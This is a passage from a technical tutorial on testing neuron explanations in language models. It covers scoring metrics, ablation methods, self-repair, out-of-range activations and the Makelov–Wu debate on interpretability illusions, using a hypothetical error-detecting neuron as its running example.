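Precision doesn't penalize a description that is too narrow, recall doesn't penalize one that is too broad, and accuracy barely changes in either case. The only measures that passed the checks for both faults were F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union. They passed on real neurons in image and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. AUROC failed, mainly because it handles rarely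 active neurons badly, and an error neuron should rarely be active.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether the correlation between a neuron's activations and its description falls when they double the list of inputs labeled as matching the description. Correlation passed when the test inputs were a fair sample, falling for over 99% of neurons, but failed when half the inputs were the neuron's top examples, falling for only about 60%. They also recommend scoring a description on different data from those used to write it.

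Even a good score depends on how the words in the description are interpreted. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions, and what the phrase covers is often unclear. "Related to mistakes" could include a wrong digit, the word "mistake" and a correction, so the researcher has to decide which of these count before scoring.

### Removing the neuron

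A neuron can carry information that the model never uses. Researchers can test whether the model uses a neuron by changing its activation and measuring a behavior that should depend on it, such as how often the model answers "no" when asked whether a faulty solution is right.

Suppose neuron D's activation is 3 at a wrong result, 0.2 at the matching right result and 0.5 on average, and let $\mathbf{v}$ be its value vector.

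| Method | New activation | Change to the residual stream | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | $-3\mathbf{v}$ | Zero may be an unusual value for the neuron |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | $-2.5\mathbf{v}$ | The mean depends on which texts go into it |
| Noise ablation | 3 plus a random number | a random multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ | Some of the signal remains, and the result depends on the amount of noise |
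| Swap from the right solution | 0.2 | $-2.8\mathbf{v}$ | It removes only what differs between the two texts |

A gated neuron's usual activation may be far from zero. If it is usually about −4, setting it to zero adds $4\mathbf{v}$ to the residual stream almost everywhere, which could damage the model even if the neuron had no role in the task. A swap at least uses a value that the neuron takes on real text.

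The control neurons should receive a change of the same size, measured by the change in activation multiplied by the length of the value vector. Rai and Yao's ablation lacked this control. If D's activation changes by 2.8 and its value vector has length 1.5, the swap has size 2.8 × 1.5 = 4.2. A neuron with a value vector of length 3 needs an activation change of only 1.4 to match it. Suppose the model normally rejects 70% of faulty solutions. If swapping D's activation lowers this to 50%, while none of 200 matched controls lowers it below 60%, D probably matters for detecting these errors. The model should also keep its usual accuracy on other tasks, since otherwise the swap may have made it worse at answering questions in general.

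### Necessary or sufficient?

Removing D's response tests whether it is necessary for the model to report an error. Copying D's activation of 3 into a run on a correct solution tests whether it is sufficient to make the model report an error that isn't there. D may be sufficient but not necessary if another neuron carries the same signal. It may be necessary but not sufficient if the model reports an error only when D and several other neurons are all active.

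A neuron can pass the sufficiency test without tracking errors. If D's value vector promotes the word "no", raising D's activation will make the model output "no" more often, whether or not D responds to errors. It would be better to measure whether the model goes back and recalculates the line with the error. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that a feature that detects "wait" isn't necessarily a reasoning feature just because amplifying it can make the model write "wait" more often and so change the rest of the text. The accuracy gains from AdaRAS steering also don't establish what the steered neurons normally do.

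If amplifying a feature fails to improve accuracy, that is also weak evidence that the feature doesn't track reasoning. Ma and colleagues amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B that had separated reasoning text from other text especially well, and none raised the model's accuracy on AIME. One left it at 26.7% and another lowered it to 10.0%. Forcing a real reasoning feature on at every token might also lower accuracy.

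Later parts of the model can compensate for an ablation and hide its effect, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose removing D lowers the logit of "no" by 0.8, but neurons in later layers then become more active and restore 0.6. The total change is 0.2, so D looks unimportant. To measure D's own contribution, the researcher can hold the later neurons at their original activations while removing D, and report this result alongside the ordinary ablation result.

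### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can put the model into a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen even if each neuron's value is normal. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1 centered at zero. One text gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's activation from the first text into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside the normal region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes, in which case any combination of normal values is normal.

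An intervention can push activations outside the region they occupy on real text. This does no harm if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is misleading if the unusual activations trigger a part of the model that is inactive on real text, and that part produces the expected answer. Grant and colleagues add that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. How the intervention works may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model's output, but it does matter to someone claiming to show how the model detects errors.

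### Can an intervention create the effect it reports?

Researchers who look for meaningful directions across many neurons have disagreed about this question. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that swapping the model's state along it changes the output as intended. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that the method can find a direction that has this effect even though the model doesn't use it.

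Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output.

| Unit | Normal value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | $x$ | 1 |

Only unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Swapping along the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). Because unit 1 differs between the two runs, the swap raises unit 2 from 0 to 2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping unit 3 would give the same output, although neither unit 1 nor unit 2 normally contributes to it.

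They found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2 model. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John then gave some milk to someone, and it should complete the sentence with "Mary". They trained a direction in one layer's neuron activations to carry the order of the two names. Swapping the activations along that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. Swapping the activations of all the layer's neurons slightly strengthened the preference. For a direction in the residual stream that they consider genuine, the same three tests gave 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%, where a figure over 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests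 that the method doesn't only find what the model has learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as reflecting how networks spread information over many units. Their strongest objection is that the check also makes unit 3, the one unit that carries the signal, look like an illusion. Part of unit 3's direction lies along a combination of units 2 and 3 that cancels out in the output. If the check removes that part, the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

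The objection matters for any test of a single neuron. A layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. On average, at least three-quarters of a single neuron's direction, measured by squared length, lies in those dimensions. The check could therefore reject a genuine effect of neuron D.

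Wu and colleagues also note that the direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. A fall of about 50% in the preference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that consistently removes half the preference is important even if it can't change the answer alone. GPT-2's usual preference is large, at odds of about 33 to 1, so the 46.7% fall that Makelov and colleagues report is not trivial in this way. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, on factual recall, which trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The training may have found a direction that only produces one answer.

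Later experiments support the warning but suggest that the problem is uncommon in ordinary swaps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways, inactive on every test prompt, in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained directions to change "he" to "she" or the reverse. For the three kinds of pathway that pushed single neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps worked mainly through planted pathways.

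In unmodified models, Liu and Chen repeated successful interventions while keeping later neurons within their normal ranges. For standard methods, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5 7B that excluded the most obvious directions, where 49 of 154 successes on a grammar task depended heavily on such activity. On planted pathways, this test detected 80% to 94% of cases in which single neurons left their normal range, but almost none in which only the combination of activations was unusual.

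Training can also exaggerate an effect without any hidden pathway. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare learned directions with swapping the model's whole state at the same point, which involves no training. In one test on film reviews, a learned direction moved Qwen2.5 0.5B's answer three times as far as swapping the whole state did. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. When they trained the direction to match the natural effect instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared.

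Neuron D is safer to test than a trained direction in one respect, because its direction is fixed and a swap gives it a value from real text. But if the researcher chose D because it had the largest effect among 250,880 neurons, the search could exaggerate that effect much as training does, so the effect has to be measured on new problems. It also has to be compared with the effect of swapping the whole layer. For example, if swapping D's activation raised the logit of "no" by 0.9, but swapping the activations of every neuron in its layer raised it by only 0.3, the other neurons would be cancelling about two-thirds of D's effect. Reporting only the 0.9 would then greatly overstate how strongly the layer signals the error to the rest of the model.
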